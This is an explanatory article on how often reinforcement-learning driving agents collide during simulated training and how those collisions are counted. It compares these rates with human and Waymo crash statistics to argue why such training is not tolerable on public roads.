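# Collisions of reinforcement learning driving agents in early training, and what they mean for training on real roads

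## How a driving agent learns by trial and error, and how its collisions are counted

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play Go and video games, and many have applied it to driving, where the agent steers, accelerates and brakes a car. Most of that training takes place in simulators, partly because the agent collides often before it drives well. A simulator can be reset after a collision, but a collision on a public road could injure someone who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Whether such an agent could learn in real traffic depends a good deal on how many collisions its training involves, and the published figures depend heavily on how researchers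 count them.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent has to find out for itself which behaviour scores well (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*). No expert tells it what to do. The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns what the car senses into steering, acceleration and braking. The policy is now usually a neural network, which can be thought of here as a very large formula with many adjustable numbers.

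*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) describes a Ford system that learns to drive on a simulated three-lane highway. The system also has a safety check that vetoes dangerous actions, which this description leaves out. Each episode begins with the simulator placing cars at random on the highway. The agent receives 27 numbers, most of which are the relative distances and speeds of up to six surrounding vehicles. The rest are its own speed and its sideways position and motion. It then picks one of twelve actions, each of which combines a speed choice (maintain, accelerate, brake or brake hard) with a lane choice (stay, go left or go right). The simulator moves the traffic forward one step and returns 27 new numbers and a reward. These steps repeat until the car hits something or the episode reaches its step limit, and the simulator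 then sets up new traffic for the next episode.

Designers choose what earns reward and what ends an episode. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They found that collision penalties were among the most common parts of the reward, along with terms for speed and for staying near the lane centre. A collision also usually ends the episode, as does reaching the goal, running out of time, straying two or three metres from the planned path or, in some papers, standing still for 30 to 60 seconds. A crash therefore tends to lower the agent's total reward both through the penalty and by ending the drive before the agent can earn more.

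The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a crash penalty of −100 fifty steps ahead counts as about −60 now.

Algorithms differ in how they turn experience into a better policy. The Ford system uses a relative of Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

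$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the reward r plus the agent's estimate for the best action in the new situation s′, minus what the agent had expected. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. A collision ends the episode, so no estimate of later rewards is added to the penalty. Other algorithms directly raise the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected, and use estimates only as an aid or not at all. Some algorithms update after every step, while others wait until the end of an episode.

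### Why the first drives go badly

At the start of training, the network's adjustable numbers are typically random, so the steering bears no useful relation to the road. García and Fernández (2015) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most RL algorithms begin with no outside knowledge of the task and improve only after gathering enough information from the environment. OpenAI's blog post *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training begins because it has not yet learned what to do.

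Designers also add randomness on purpose. An agent that always took the action it currently rated highest might never discover a better one, so it has to explore by trying actions whose outcome it does not yet know. In the most common method, called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and its best-rated action otherwise. If it decides ten times a second and ε is 0.1, it takes a random action about once a second. Eight of the twelve actions in the Ford set-up include a lane change, so two thirds of those random actions would include one, whether or not there is a car alongside. Kiran and colleagues observe that an agent should explore most at the beginning, when it knows least. Random actions are therefore most frequent when the agent's policy is at its worst.

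When steering and throttle are continuous, some algorithms add noise that persists from one step to the next, so the car veers for a while instead of jittering around its course. This suits a vehicle with inertia, but it may also be more dangerous. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that exploration that follows a coherent plan over time could do more harm than scattered random actions.

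The agent learns that an action is dangerous mainly by taking it. Nageshrao and colleagues describe a highway with concrete blocks along the right-hand side. A human driver can see that moving right from the rightmost lane is dangerous, but an ε-greedy agent may have to hit the blocks several times before its value estimates reflect this. Even after training, there is a small chance that it will pick the fatal action, because the network only approximates the true value of each action.

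One crash may not be enough to teach the agent to avoid the error that caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that a collision gives a reward of −100, the learning rate is 0.1 and every estimate starts at zero. The first crash lowers the estimate for the final action to −10, so the agent will now prefer any other action in that exact situation. But the driving error usually came earlier. A car that is already too close and too fast will crash whichever of the twelve actions the agent takes. Because the update passes back only the estimate for the *best* next action, the value of that situation stays at zero until the agent has crashed once with each action. An update can lower the estimate for the action that led there only after those twelve crashes. This example assumes a table with a separate entry for each situation. A neural network generalizes between similar situations, so it may need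 far fewer crashes, but it can also generalize wrongly.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which proposes a driving agent guided partly by a vision-language model, calls traditional RL's dependence on collisions "an insurmountable barrier to real-world deployment". The mechanism alone doesn't support so strong a claim, because designers can also penalise near misses. Some of the papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed subtract reward, for example, when a pedestrian comes inside a safety buffer or when the time left before an impact gets short. The agent then receives a penalty before it hits anything, but only for dangers that the designer anticipated.

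### Safe exploration as a research problem

This problem is called safe exploration, and research on it predates most work on deep networks for driving. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández asked how an agent can avoid, or at least minimise, the damage that exploring causes, and tested their answer on tasks including automatic car parking and helicopter hovering. Their 2015 survey grouped such work under the name safe reinforcement learning and noted that most exploration methods don't account for the risk of actions. Amodei and colleagues later listed safe exploration among five practical problems in AI safety. They argued that a bad action in a video game can do only limited harm, whereas a robot helicopter may fly into the ground, and that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to tell which actions to avoid. The problem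 is still open, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proposes handing control to a cautious existing policy whenever further exploration would risk exceeding a limit on accumulated safety cost.

### Collisions in training and collisions in tests

García and Fernández define safe RL as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Because of the "and/or", an agent could crash thousands of times while it learns and still meet the definition if it then completes every test drive without a collision.

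Papers often highlight the test collision rate. To obtain it, researchers freeze the finished policy, usually turn exploration off, and run a fixed number of episodes. This is a fair way to judge a finished controller, but it leaves out collisions during training. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), which works with OpenAI's simulated robots rather than cars, reports fewer safety errors in the final test than in training. In that test, each policy ran for 50 episodes and used the average of its possible actions instead of drawing one at random. The researchers also adjusted a setting that they had held fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration. The paper attributes the drop in errors to this adjustment.

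In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (the paper behind Safety Gym), Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend a safety measure that covers all of the agent's actual experience, not just separate test runs. Some driving papers, such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), now report both the number of collisions in training and the collision rate in deployment.

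### Four ways to count

Even when only collisions during training are counted, the same run can yield very different collision figures. In a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps, divided into 100 episodes, the car covers 5 kilometres and 20 episodes end in a collision. At ten steps per second, this is about 17 minutes of driving at an average of 18 km/h.

| Count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
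| Share of episodes ending in collision | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Collisions per thousand steps | 20 ÷ 10 | 2 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 20 ÷ 5 | 4 |
| Total over the run | 20 | 20 |

The share of episodes that end in a collision depends on how the designer divides the driving into episodes. If a shorter time limit splits the same 10,000 steps into 200 episodes and the car still crashes 20 times, the share falls to 10%, although the car drives no more safely. Ending an episode as soon as the car drifts out of its lane also stops some drives just before a crash, so they are recorded as lane departures. On a real road, the car would keep going towards whatever is beside the lane.

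Counting collisions per thousand steps makes a car that moves slowly or stands still look safer. An agent that collides 20 times in 10,000 steps has a rate of 2, but if it spends another 10,000 steps parked at the kerb, its rate drops to 1. The rate also halves if the agent makes twenty decisions a second instead of ten, because the same 17 minutes of driving then contain 20,000 steps.

A collision rate per kilometre is harder to lower by standing still, and distance is the natural unit for comparison with human drivers. But the rate depends on the road. If an agent has 20 collisions in 5 kilometres, another 5 kilometres on an empty motorway without a collision would lower its rate from 4 per kilometre to 2. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports 1.21 collisions with other vehicles per kilometre for an already trained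 driving model on the routes of one simulated town, and 1.63 for the same model on those of another.

The total is the easiest measure to lower, because stopping training sooner is enough. Halving the invented run would cut its total from 20 to 10 if the crashes were evenly spread, but the car would have learned less. A longer run can lower the rate while raising the total. Another 10,000 steps with five collisions would raise the total to 25 but reduce the rate from 2 to 1.25 per thousand steps. Ray and colleagues prefer a rate (total safety cost divided by total steps) because it lets them compare runs of somewhat different lengths, though they concede that a much longer run could "average away" harm done early on. That seems a reasonable trade-off for benchmarking in a simulator. For training on a road, the total matters more, because nothing later in the run undoes an earlier injury.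 But the total is meaningful only alongside the distance driven and the skill the agent had reached by the end.

Papers do not always make clear which count they use. Delavari and colleagues found 95 different evaluation metrics in the work they reviewed, and they define "collision rate" as the frequency of collisions per episode *or* over the whole evaluation period. *DriveMind* (2025) plots a single run of a million steps in several ways. The collision rate declines only from about 0.9 to 0.75, while the average gap between collisions grows from a few hundred steps to tens of thousands. The rate is probably the share of episodes with a collision. *DriveMind* describes it as crashes per timestep, which cannot be right, because 0.75 would then mean a crash on three steps out of four.

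None of the four counts distinguishes scraping a bollard from hitting a pedestrian. *DriveVLM-RL* therefore counts "extreme" collisions separately and uses that count to measure how well the agent protects vulnerable road users.

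## How often learning agents collide before they can drive

An agent that learns to drive by trial and error in a simulator may collide thousands of times before it drives tolerably, and some agents still collide in most of their episodes when training ends. The number of collisions depends on the algorithm, the simulated course, the random seed and the counting method.

### Training totals in MetaDrive

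*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training a driving agent in MetaDrive, an open-source simulator. The agents practised on 20 road layouts with randomly placed obstacles. Each collision with another vehicle or an obstacle added 1 to the safety cost, a running total separate from the reward. Driving off the road lowered the reward but, by the paper's definition, added nothing to the safety cost. After training, the researchers tested each agent on 10 new layouts.

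Three agents, PPO, SAC and DSAC, learned without human help. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from each batch of driving and then discards it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. DSAC is a variant of SAC that estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. HG-DAgger, IWR, PVP and the paper's own method, H-DSAC, each trained with a human at a steering wheel who could take over. CQL and BC did not drive during training and learned only from 50,000 steps of recorded human driving.

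| Driver | Training steps | Total safety cost | Cost per 1,000 steps | Cost per test episode | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 45,120 ± 21,110 | 45 | 3.92 | 44% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | 7,940 ± 3,240 | 7.9 | 1.00 | 73% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | 7,440 ± 3,590 | 7.4 | 0.47 | 77% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56.13 | 1.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 48.78 | 0.98 | 4.00 | 70% |
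| PVP | 50,000 | 33.67 ± 3.46 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32.12 ± 4.68 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 83% |
| Human demonstrator | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 97% |
| CQL | recordings only | – | – | 1.45 | 9% |
| BC | recordings only | – | – | 0.12 | 0% |

The ± figures show the spread between runs with different random seeds (a seed is the number that determines a run's random events). Li and colleagues trained the solo agents five times each, and PVP and H-DSAC three times each. The rates per thousand steps come from dividing their totals.

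H-DSAC is about 250 times safer than SAC by total but only about 12 times safer by rate, because the SAC run was 20 times as long. The two agents ended up with broadly similar skill, but the 250-fold figure is a fair comparison only if SAC needed all million steps to reach that skill, and the table can't show whether it did.

The 12-fold figure has a different weakness, because it compares SAC's average over its whole run, including its better driving late on, with H-DSAC's average over its first 50,000 steps. If, for illustration, half of SAC's cost fell in its first 100,000 steps, its rate in that period would be about 40 per thousand steps, some 60 times H-DSAC's. H-DSAC's rate is also partly due to the human, who drove for 14,800 of the 50,000 steps.

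It is safest to treat safety cost totals such as 7,940 as upper limits on the number of crashes. The paper adds 1 to the total for each collision, but it does not specify whether a car that scrapes along an obstacle for twenty steps adds 1 or 20. PPO and IWR average about four units of cost per test episode, so a drive can evidently continue after a collision, and a single contact could last many steps. At ten steps per second, the frequency that the researchers used on a real vehicle, PPO's training total comes to one unit of cost every 2.2 seconds, which is suspiciously frequent for separate crashes.

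The human demonstrator, who used a racing wheel and watched the road on a screen, collided 23 times in 50,000 steps, or about once every three and a half minutes at ten steps per second. Ordinary motorists collide far less often, so the simulated course must be much harsher than a real road, and the rates in the table are not a reliable guide to how often these agents would collide in real traffic. The rates are more useful for comparing drivers on the same course, where SAC's was about 17 times the human's and PPO's was nearly 100 times.

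Even those comparisons are rough. For the three solo agents, the spread between seeds is 41% to 48% of the average, so one run can easily have twice the cost of another run of the same algorithm. SAC and DSAC differ by only 500, so their order means little. PPO's much higher total is harder to attribute to chance, and it also did worst of the three in the tests. One likely reason is that PPO discards its experience and so learns less from each step, though the experiment did not test this separately.

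### Twelve agents in a simulated town

*DriveVLM-RL* provides several collision measures for the same agents. The researchers trained twelve agents in CARLA's Town 2, a compact European-style town, and ran each with three seeds. The traffic consisted of 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. An episode ended if the car hit anything, stayed below 1 km/h for more than 90 seconds or strayed more than three metres from the lane centre. Otherwise it continued for 3,000 metres. The agents used either SAC or PPO and differed mainly in their reward. These are the average results for six of them at the end of training:

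| Agent | Basis of the reward | Metres per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km | Collisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIRL-SAC | −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 14 | 8% | 131 | 3.0 |
| VLM-SR | Match between camera image and a described goal | 53 | 2% | 43 | 0.19 |
| Chen-SAC | Hand-tuned mix of speed, safety and smoothness | 561 | 29% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| ChatScene-PPO | Smooth control | 672 | 82% | 1.7 | 0.60 |
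| Revolve-auto | Program code written by a language model | 1,284 | 93% | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| DriveVLM-RL | Risk judged by vision-language models | 1,347 | 19% | 1.6 | 0.36 |

Revolve-auto collided in 93% of its episodes, the highest share of all twelve agents, but it had the lowest reported collision rate per kilometre because it usually drove more than a kilometre before crashing. VLM-SR had the lowest collision rates per episode and per thousand steps because it drove at an average of only 1.5 km/h. TIRL-SAC was penalised for crashing but not rewarded for driving. It collided in only 8% of its episodes, but it drove an average of just 14 metres per episode.

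The columns are not fully consistent. Since a collision ends the episode, DriveVLM-RL's 19% and 1,347 metres should give about 0.14 collisions per kilometre, less than a tenth of the 1.6 that the paper reports. The researchers may have calculated a rate for each episode and then averaged the rates, in which case a crash after ten metres would count as 100 collisions per kilometre and pull the average up sharply. The columns may also cover different stretches of training. If the simple division is right, DriveVLM-RL replaces Revolve-auto as the agent with the lowest rate per kilometre of the twelve.

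Some of these drives also failed without a collision. If DriveVLM-RL averaged 1,347 metres, at most 45% of its episodes can have reached 3,000 metres, and 19% ended in a collision. If these figures describe the same episodes, at least a third ended with the car stuck or more than three metres off its line.

The paper gives cumulative totals only for a separate experiment, in which hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist neither reduced the agent's reward nor ended the episode. The three agents in that experiment each averaged between 476 and 608 such collisions during training. DriveVLM-RL had the fewest, but its total varied by ±176 between seeds, so three runs are not enough to establish that it collides less than the next agent, which averaged 556.

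### How the collision rate changes during training

Collision rates are often high early in training, but they do not always fall much afterwards. In the million-step *DriveMind* run, the rate fell only from about 0.9 to 0.75. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the main agent's rate fell to between 0.15 and 0.20, but that agent was an exception among those that covered any distance. Revolve-auto and a related agent levelled off near 1.0, with no meaningful fall during training. Chen-SAC and ChatScene-PPO also kept colliding at high rates throughout.

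The collision rate can rise during training. In the experiment without collision penalties, the share of ChatScene-PPO's episodes with a vehicle collision climbed above 0.8 within 250,000 steps and stayed there. The paper attributes this to a reward that encouraged aggressive driving. Another reason may be that an untrained agent leaves its lane within a few metres, which ends the episode before it can reach another car. Once it can hold the lane and pick up speed, it gets further into traffic and has more cars to hit. A low share of collisions in the first episodes would therefore be weak evidence that an agent is safe.

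Collisions can also take a long time to become less frequent even when the designers give the agent a lot of help. Klose and Mester (2019), in *Simulated Autonomous Driving in a Realistic Driving Environment using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a digital model of the small German town of Gelnhausen from map data. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. A separate module found the open road ahead and allowed only steering commands that pointed roughly along it. Hitting the kerb counted as a collision, after which the car reappeared at one of 64 places in the town.

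For the first 100,000 time steps, the agent chose at random among the permitted actions that kept the throttle on. After that, the probability of a random action halved about every 69,000 steps. The average reward of ten trained agents rose strongly once this decline began. After about five million steps, or 40 hours of computing, the agents drove with almost no collisions. Klose and Mester attributed most of the remaining collisions to the sensors and the target speed. The sensors reached 12 metres, so at the target speed of 8 metres per second the agent had 1.5 seconds' warning.

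They do not report how many times the agents hit the kerb in those five million steps. They plot the average reward, which combines a 20-point penalty for a collision with penalties for jerky steering, poor lane position and the wrong speed. A rising curve shows that the agents were driving better overall, but readers can't calculate the number of collisions from it.

An agent's reward can fall even when it isn't colliding more often. In a more recent example, the bachelor's thesis *RL in a dynamic environment* (2025), van Veen trained three agents to drive up to 20 metres across a junction in CARLA, with a penalty of 10,000 points for a collision. The goal moved further away as training went on. The agent also lost points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, so a longer drive could lower the total reward even if the car hit nothing. The SAC agent's reward fell for several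 hundred episodes, although by the end it could complete the full distance. The thesis was meant to compare collision avoidance, but two of the three experiments stopped early and it gives no collision counts.

In the same project, passing cars sometimes hit the agent as soon as it appeared on the road, so van Veen excluded episodes of fewer than ten steps from the training data. That is sensible if the aim is to judge the agent's decisions, since it had no time to make any, but any count based on those data would leave out some collisions.

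Even when studies count collisions, the results can vary widely between runs with different seeds. In *DriveVLM-RL*, an agent called LORD averaged 61 collisions per kilometre, with a spread of ±75 across three seeds. It drove only 111 metres per episode on average, so a few early crashes could have a large effect on that rate. The share of episodes with a collision was steadier for some agents than for others. It was 0.407 ± 0.01 for VLM-RL and 0.403 ± 0.16 for ASAP-PPO, so a single run would be a much better guide to VLM-RL's average than to ASAP-PPO's.

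### Low collision rates after training

An agent that collides often in training can still do well in tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* reports training a plain DQN for 500,000 steps in each of six CARLA scenarios. The share of training episodes without a collision was 0.000 in five scenarios and 0.047 in the sixth. Episodes lasted at most 320 steps, so each run had at least 1,560 of them. This implies roughly 1,560 or more collisions in each of the five worst runs. Yet in tests, the DQN trained to merge from a slip road completed 97.3% of its episodes without a collision.

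The training figure calls for some caution, because an agent that passed 97% of its tests had virtually no collision-free episodes late in training. The paper defines the measure in one place as the share of training episodes without a collision and in another as the number of training collisions. Only the share fits the results, because the paper's own method scores 1.000 and the text describes its training as collision-free. Exploration, which tests usually switch off, may explain part of the gap between training and testing. An agent that acted at random on one step in ten would make about 32 random choices in a full episode, but the gap is still surprising.

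Even after many collisions in training, the agents did not reliably learn to drive well. In ordinary two-lane traffic, the same kind of DQN collided in 91.4% of its test episodes.

Some tests report much lower collision rates. Techno-Science, a science news site, describes a simulated car that predicts several possible movements of the vehicles around it before it accelerates or changes lane. The researchers trained the prediction component on 2,325 real trajectories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The car's collision rate was 0.1% in the reference scenario, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for four other machine-learning methods. In traffic that was 50% denser, its rate was 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for two comparison methods.

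These appear to be results for trained agents. The article says that the anticipation module steers the agent away from unrealistic actions during trial-and-error learning, but does not say how many collisions occurred in that phase. The figures are hard to check because the article does not name the researchers or a journal, or explain whether 0.1% means one collision per thousand drives. They do suggest that test results can depend heavily on the scenario. In emergency braking tests, the new system's rate rose to 1.0%, and two competing methods collided about 24% of the time.

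An agent that doesn't drive can also have a very low test figure. VLM-RM, one of the twelve agents in *DriveVLM-RL*, had no collisions in its tests but covered an average of 3.6 metres per episode. In the MetaDrive experiment, BC had the lowest cost per test episode, well below the human's, but never reached its destination.

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

The studies differ in what they count, when they count it and what happens next.

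| Study | Simulated task | Part of training covered | What counts as a collision | After a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | MetaDrive roads with obstacles | All 1,000,000 steps for the solo agents | Contact with a vehicle or obstacle | The drive can continue |
| *DriveVLM-RL*, main experiment | CARLA town with mixed traffic | End of training | Contact with road users or fixed objects | The episode ends |
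| *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* | CARLA highway | Training episodes in runs of 500,000 steps | Contact registered by a collision sensor | The episode ends |
| Klose and Mester | Model of a small town | No count published, reward curve only | Contact with the kerb | The car restarts elsewhere |

Converting the figures to one unit does not make them comparable. Per thousand steps, SAC had a safety cost of 7.9 in MetaDrive, and Chen-SAC, which uses the same basic algorithm, had 1.8 collisions in CARLA. The highway DQN had at least about 3.1 collisions in its five worst scenarios. These figures don't show that the MetaDrive agent was the most dangerous of the three. Its figure covers all of training, including the worst period, while Chen-SAC's describes the agent at the end of training. The MetaDrive course also had so many obstacles that a human driver kept hitting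 them, and a car there could collide several times in one drive.

The highway figure comes from slow traffic. Surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 metres per second, and the agent could not exceed 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. A thousand steps lasted 125 seconds, compared with 100 seconds at ten steps per second. Differences in step length are easy to correct for, but there is no such correction for differences in traffic density or the number of obstacles.

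Severity is even harder to compare. *DriveVLM-RL* averages collision speed in training over every step, counting steps without a collision as zero, so the result would be tiny even if the car occasionally crashed at speed. The 0.04 km/h it lists for ASAP-PPO therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that this agent often touched other objects while creeping along. In the tests, where the average covers only actual collisions, ASAP-PPO hit things at about 7 km/h and Chen-SAC at 16 km/h.

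## Why a crash rate tolerated in simulation is not tolerable on a road

The case against training a driving agent in traffic depends on how much harm its collisions could do, how often it would crash compared with a human driver, and whether the people it endangers have any say. The potential for harm is not enough by itself, because human drivers injure people too and the law still lets them drive.

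### What happens after a crash

In a simulator, the designers decide what happens when a car collides. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, compared three options for this in GPUDrive, a simulator built on traffic scenes recorded on real roads by the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained by self-play, with one policy driving up to 64 cars in a scene, so the agent learns among copies of itself. Each scene lasts about nine seconds, at ten steps per second, and each car tries to reach the place where the recorded car ended up.

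The first option is to ignore the collision, so the car drives on undamaged and at most loses some reward. This gives the agent varied experience. But a car that moves at random hits the road edge far more often than it reaches its goal, so penalties can outweigh rewards and the agent may learn to stay where it is. The second option removes the car on impact. It needs no penalty, because a removed car can't reach its goal. The third option stops the car where it crashed, and the other cars have to learn to drive around it. Cornelisse and colleagues consider stopping the closest of the three to a real collision.

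They nevertheless let their own agents drive on after a collision. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and each collision penalty subtracted 0.75, so a car that was penalized once and still arrived scored 0.25, while a car that stayed put scored 0. This scoring is a sensible way to stop a simulated agent from freezing, but on a road it would reward a car for driving through a crash to reach its goal.

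Under removal, most cars disappear within 10 steps, or one second of driving, at the start of training. The drawback listed in the paper is that the simulator slows down because it has to set up new scenes so often. It is still fast enough to run a great many scenes. In the main experiment, a single graphics processor generated two billion steps in 24 hours, equal to more than six years of non-stop driving.

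None of the simulator's three options for handling a collision exists on a road. Even stopping, the most realistic, leaves out most of the consequences of a crash, because the wreck stays in place for a few seconds and then the next scene begins with every car intact. A real crash can knock a sensor out of line or bend the steering, and the agent then has to control a car that works differently from the one it was learning to drive. Traffic backs up and people get out of their cars. The agent also can't go back to the moment before the crash and try braking half a second earlier.

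A company with enough spare cars could replace the damaged ones, and a closed track with soft targets would allow something like a reset. Damage to the car and being unable to replay the scene therefore make road training slow and expensive, which is a problem for the developer rather than an ethical objection. Injuries do raise an ethical objection because nobody can undo them, and the strength of that objection depends on how often they would happen.

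### How often people and driverless fleets crash

In 2024, vehicles in the United States covered 3.29 trillion miles and were in an estimated 6.18 million police-reported crashes, according to *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. About 1.68 million of the crashes caused injuries but no deaths, and 36,297 were fatal. That is one police-reported crash per 533,000 miles, one injury crash per 2 million miles and one fatal crash per 91 million miles. NHTSA (2026) puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024.

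Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so any one car is in a crash more often than these distances suggest, and rates per vehicle are a better comparison for a single learning agent. The National Safety Council, a US non-profit, lists NHTSA's estimate of 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2024, or one for every 301,000 miles driven. The council's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or one for every 141,000 miles.

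Published crash rates now exist for driverless fleets too. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company did the analysis itself, but used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and that other researchers can download. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, independently counted crashes for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, in about 50 million driverless miles.

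| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo, no driver | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | about 4.0 | about 1.3 | IIHS |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | Waymo |

The figures in the first row come from dividing IIHS's crash count by the mileage and then applying its finding that Waymo's rate was 68% below the human one. That row can't be compared with the others because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and, for injuries, adds an allowance for unreported crashes. All of these can raise the human rate. IIHS also found that Waymo's rate was 76% below the human one in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% above it in Austin. IIHS could not calculate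 rates for other driverless fleets because their operators did not publish their mileage.

### An hour of learning in traffic

The SAC agent in the MetaDrive experiment accumulated 7.9 units of safety cost per thousand steps. At ten steps per second, or 36,000 an hour, it would accumulate about 284 units an hour. If a human driver averages 30 miles per hour, the US rate of one police-reported crash per 301,000 miles equals one in about 10,000 hours. By this rough calculation, the agent appears to crash nearly three million times as often as a human driver.

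That ratio is much too high, because the two counts measure different things. In MetaDrive, touching a cone counts the same as hitting a car, and one long scrape may count several times. Drivers don't call the police after touching a cone. Even on real roads, most of the contacts that driverless car companies have had to report were minor. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 such crashes would normally have been reported to the police, and notes that the rules once required companies to log a scraped undercarriage. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

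But the correction would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if only one unit of cost in a thousand stood for an injury, the agent would injure someone about every three and a half hours. An average US driver is in a police-reported injury crash about once in 36,000 hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour.

Cornelisse and colleagues report that their self-play agents, which drive on more realistic roads, still crash about once every 30 minutes after training. This fits their reported collision rate of 0.5% in nine-second scenes, which counts only cars that had more than two metres to drive. The people who drove in the recorded scenes rarely or never collided. At 30 miles per hour, two crashes an hour is about 20,000 times the US rate for police-reported crashes. It is about 1,000 times a much higher human rate that the paper also cites, one crash per 24,800 kilometres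 in San Francisco.

This count, too, includes even the lightest touch between two cars. On the other hand, the scenes contained no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and these agents had finished training. An agent in its first hours would do far worse. The ratio depends heavily on the benchmark, but the agent is far worse than a human driver by all of these benchmarks.

### Who bears the risk

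Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi hasn't chosen to be exposed to its risks, and usually can't tell whether the car is running a finished policy or taking exploratory actions. According to NHTSA, 38% of the people who died on US roads in 2024 were pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or others outside an enclosed vehicle. Large trucks put even more of the risk on others. Crashes involving them killed 5,340 people, of whom 4,420 were not in the truck.

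Every driver exposes strangers to some risk without asking them, so lack of consent can't be the whole objection. People accept this risk partly because it is small on each trip and partly because it is roughly mutual, since most of those who bear it also drive or depend on others who do. Training an agent from scratch in traffic would create a far larger risk, and it would not be mutual, because it would fall on whoever happened to live near the training route while the developer would be the first to gain.

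A developer could argue that everyone gains in the end if training produces a car with Waymo's injury rate. This is a serious argument, since on Waymo's figures human drivers would have been involved in about 840 more injury crashes over the distance its cars have driven. But the people the agent hit in its first month would not be the ones who benefited years later. The argument also works only if the developer has no safer way to give the agent the same skill.

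Exploration also raises a question about responsibility. A person who drifts into the next lane has usually had a lapse, but an ε-greedy agent can do so because an engineer set the probability of a random action in advance and could have worked out the consequences. At one random action per second, the Ford system's set of actions would produce about 2,400 random lane-change commands an hour. A crash caused by one of them is hard to call an accident in the ordinary sense. A safety driver (a person in the driving seat who can take over) may fail to prevent the crash, but did not choose the setting that caused it.

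California already places some of the blame for a driverless car's apparent traffic violations on its manufacturer. Since 1 July 2026, police officers there have been able to issue a notice for such a violation, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

### What the rules allow

That procedure is part of regulations that California adopted on 28 April 2026. Some took effect immediately, and others are being phased in. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety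 case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

California's regulations count a drive as testing if its aim is "assessing, demonstrating, and validating" what the automated system can do, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This describes a system that already has capabilities to check. The definition doesn't mention training or clearly exclude it, so a company with a testing permit might be able to keep adjusting its driving policy during tests.

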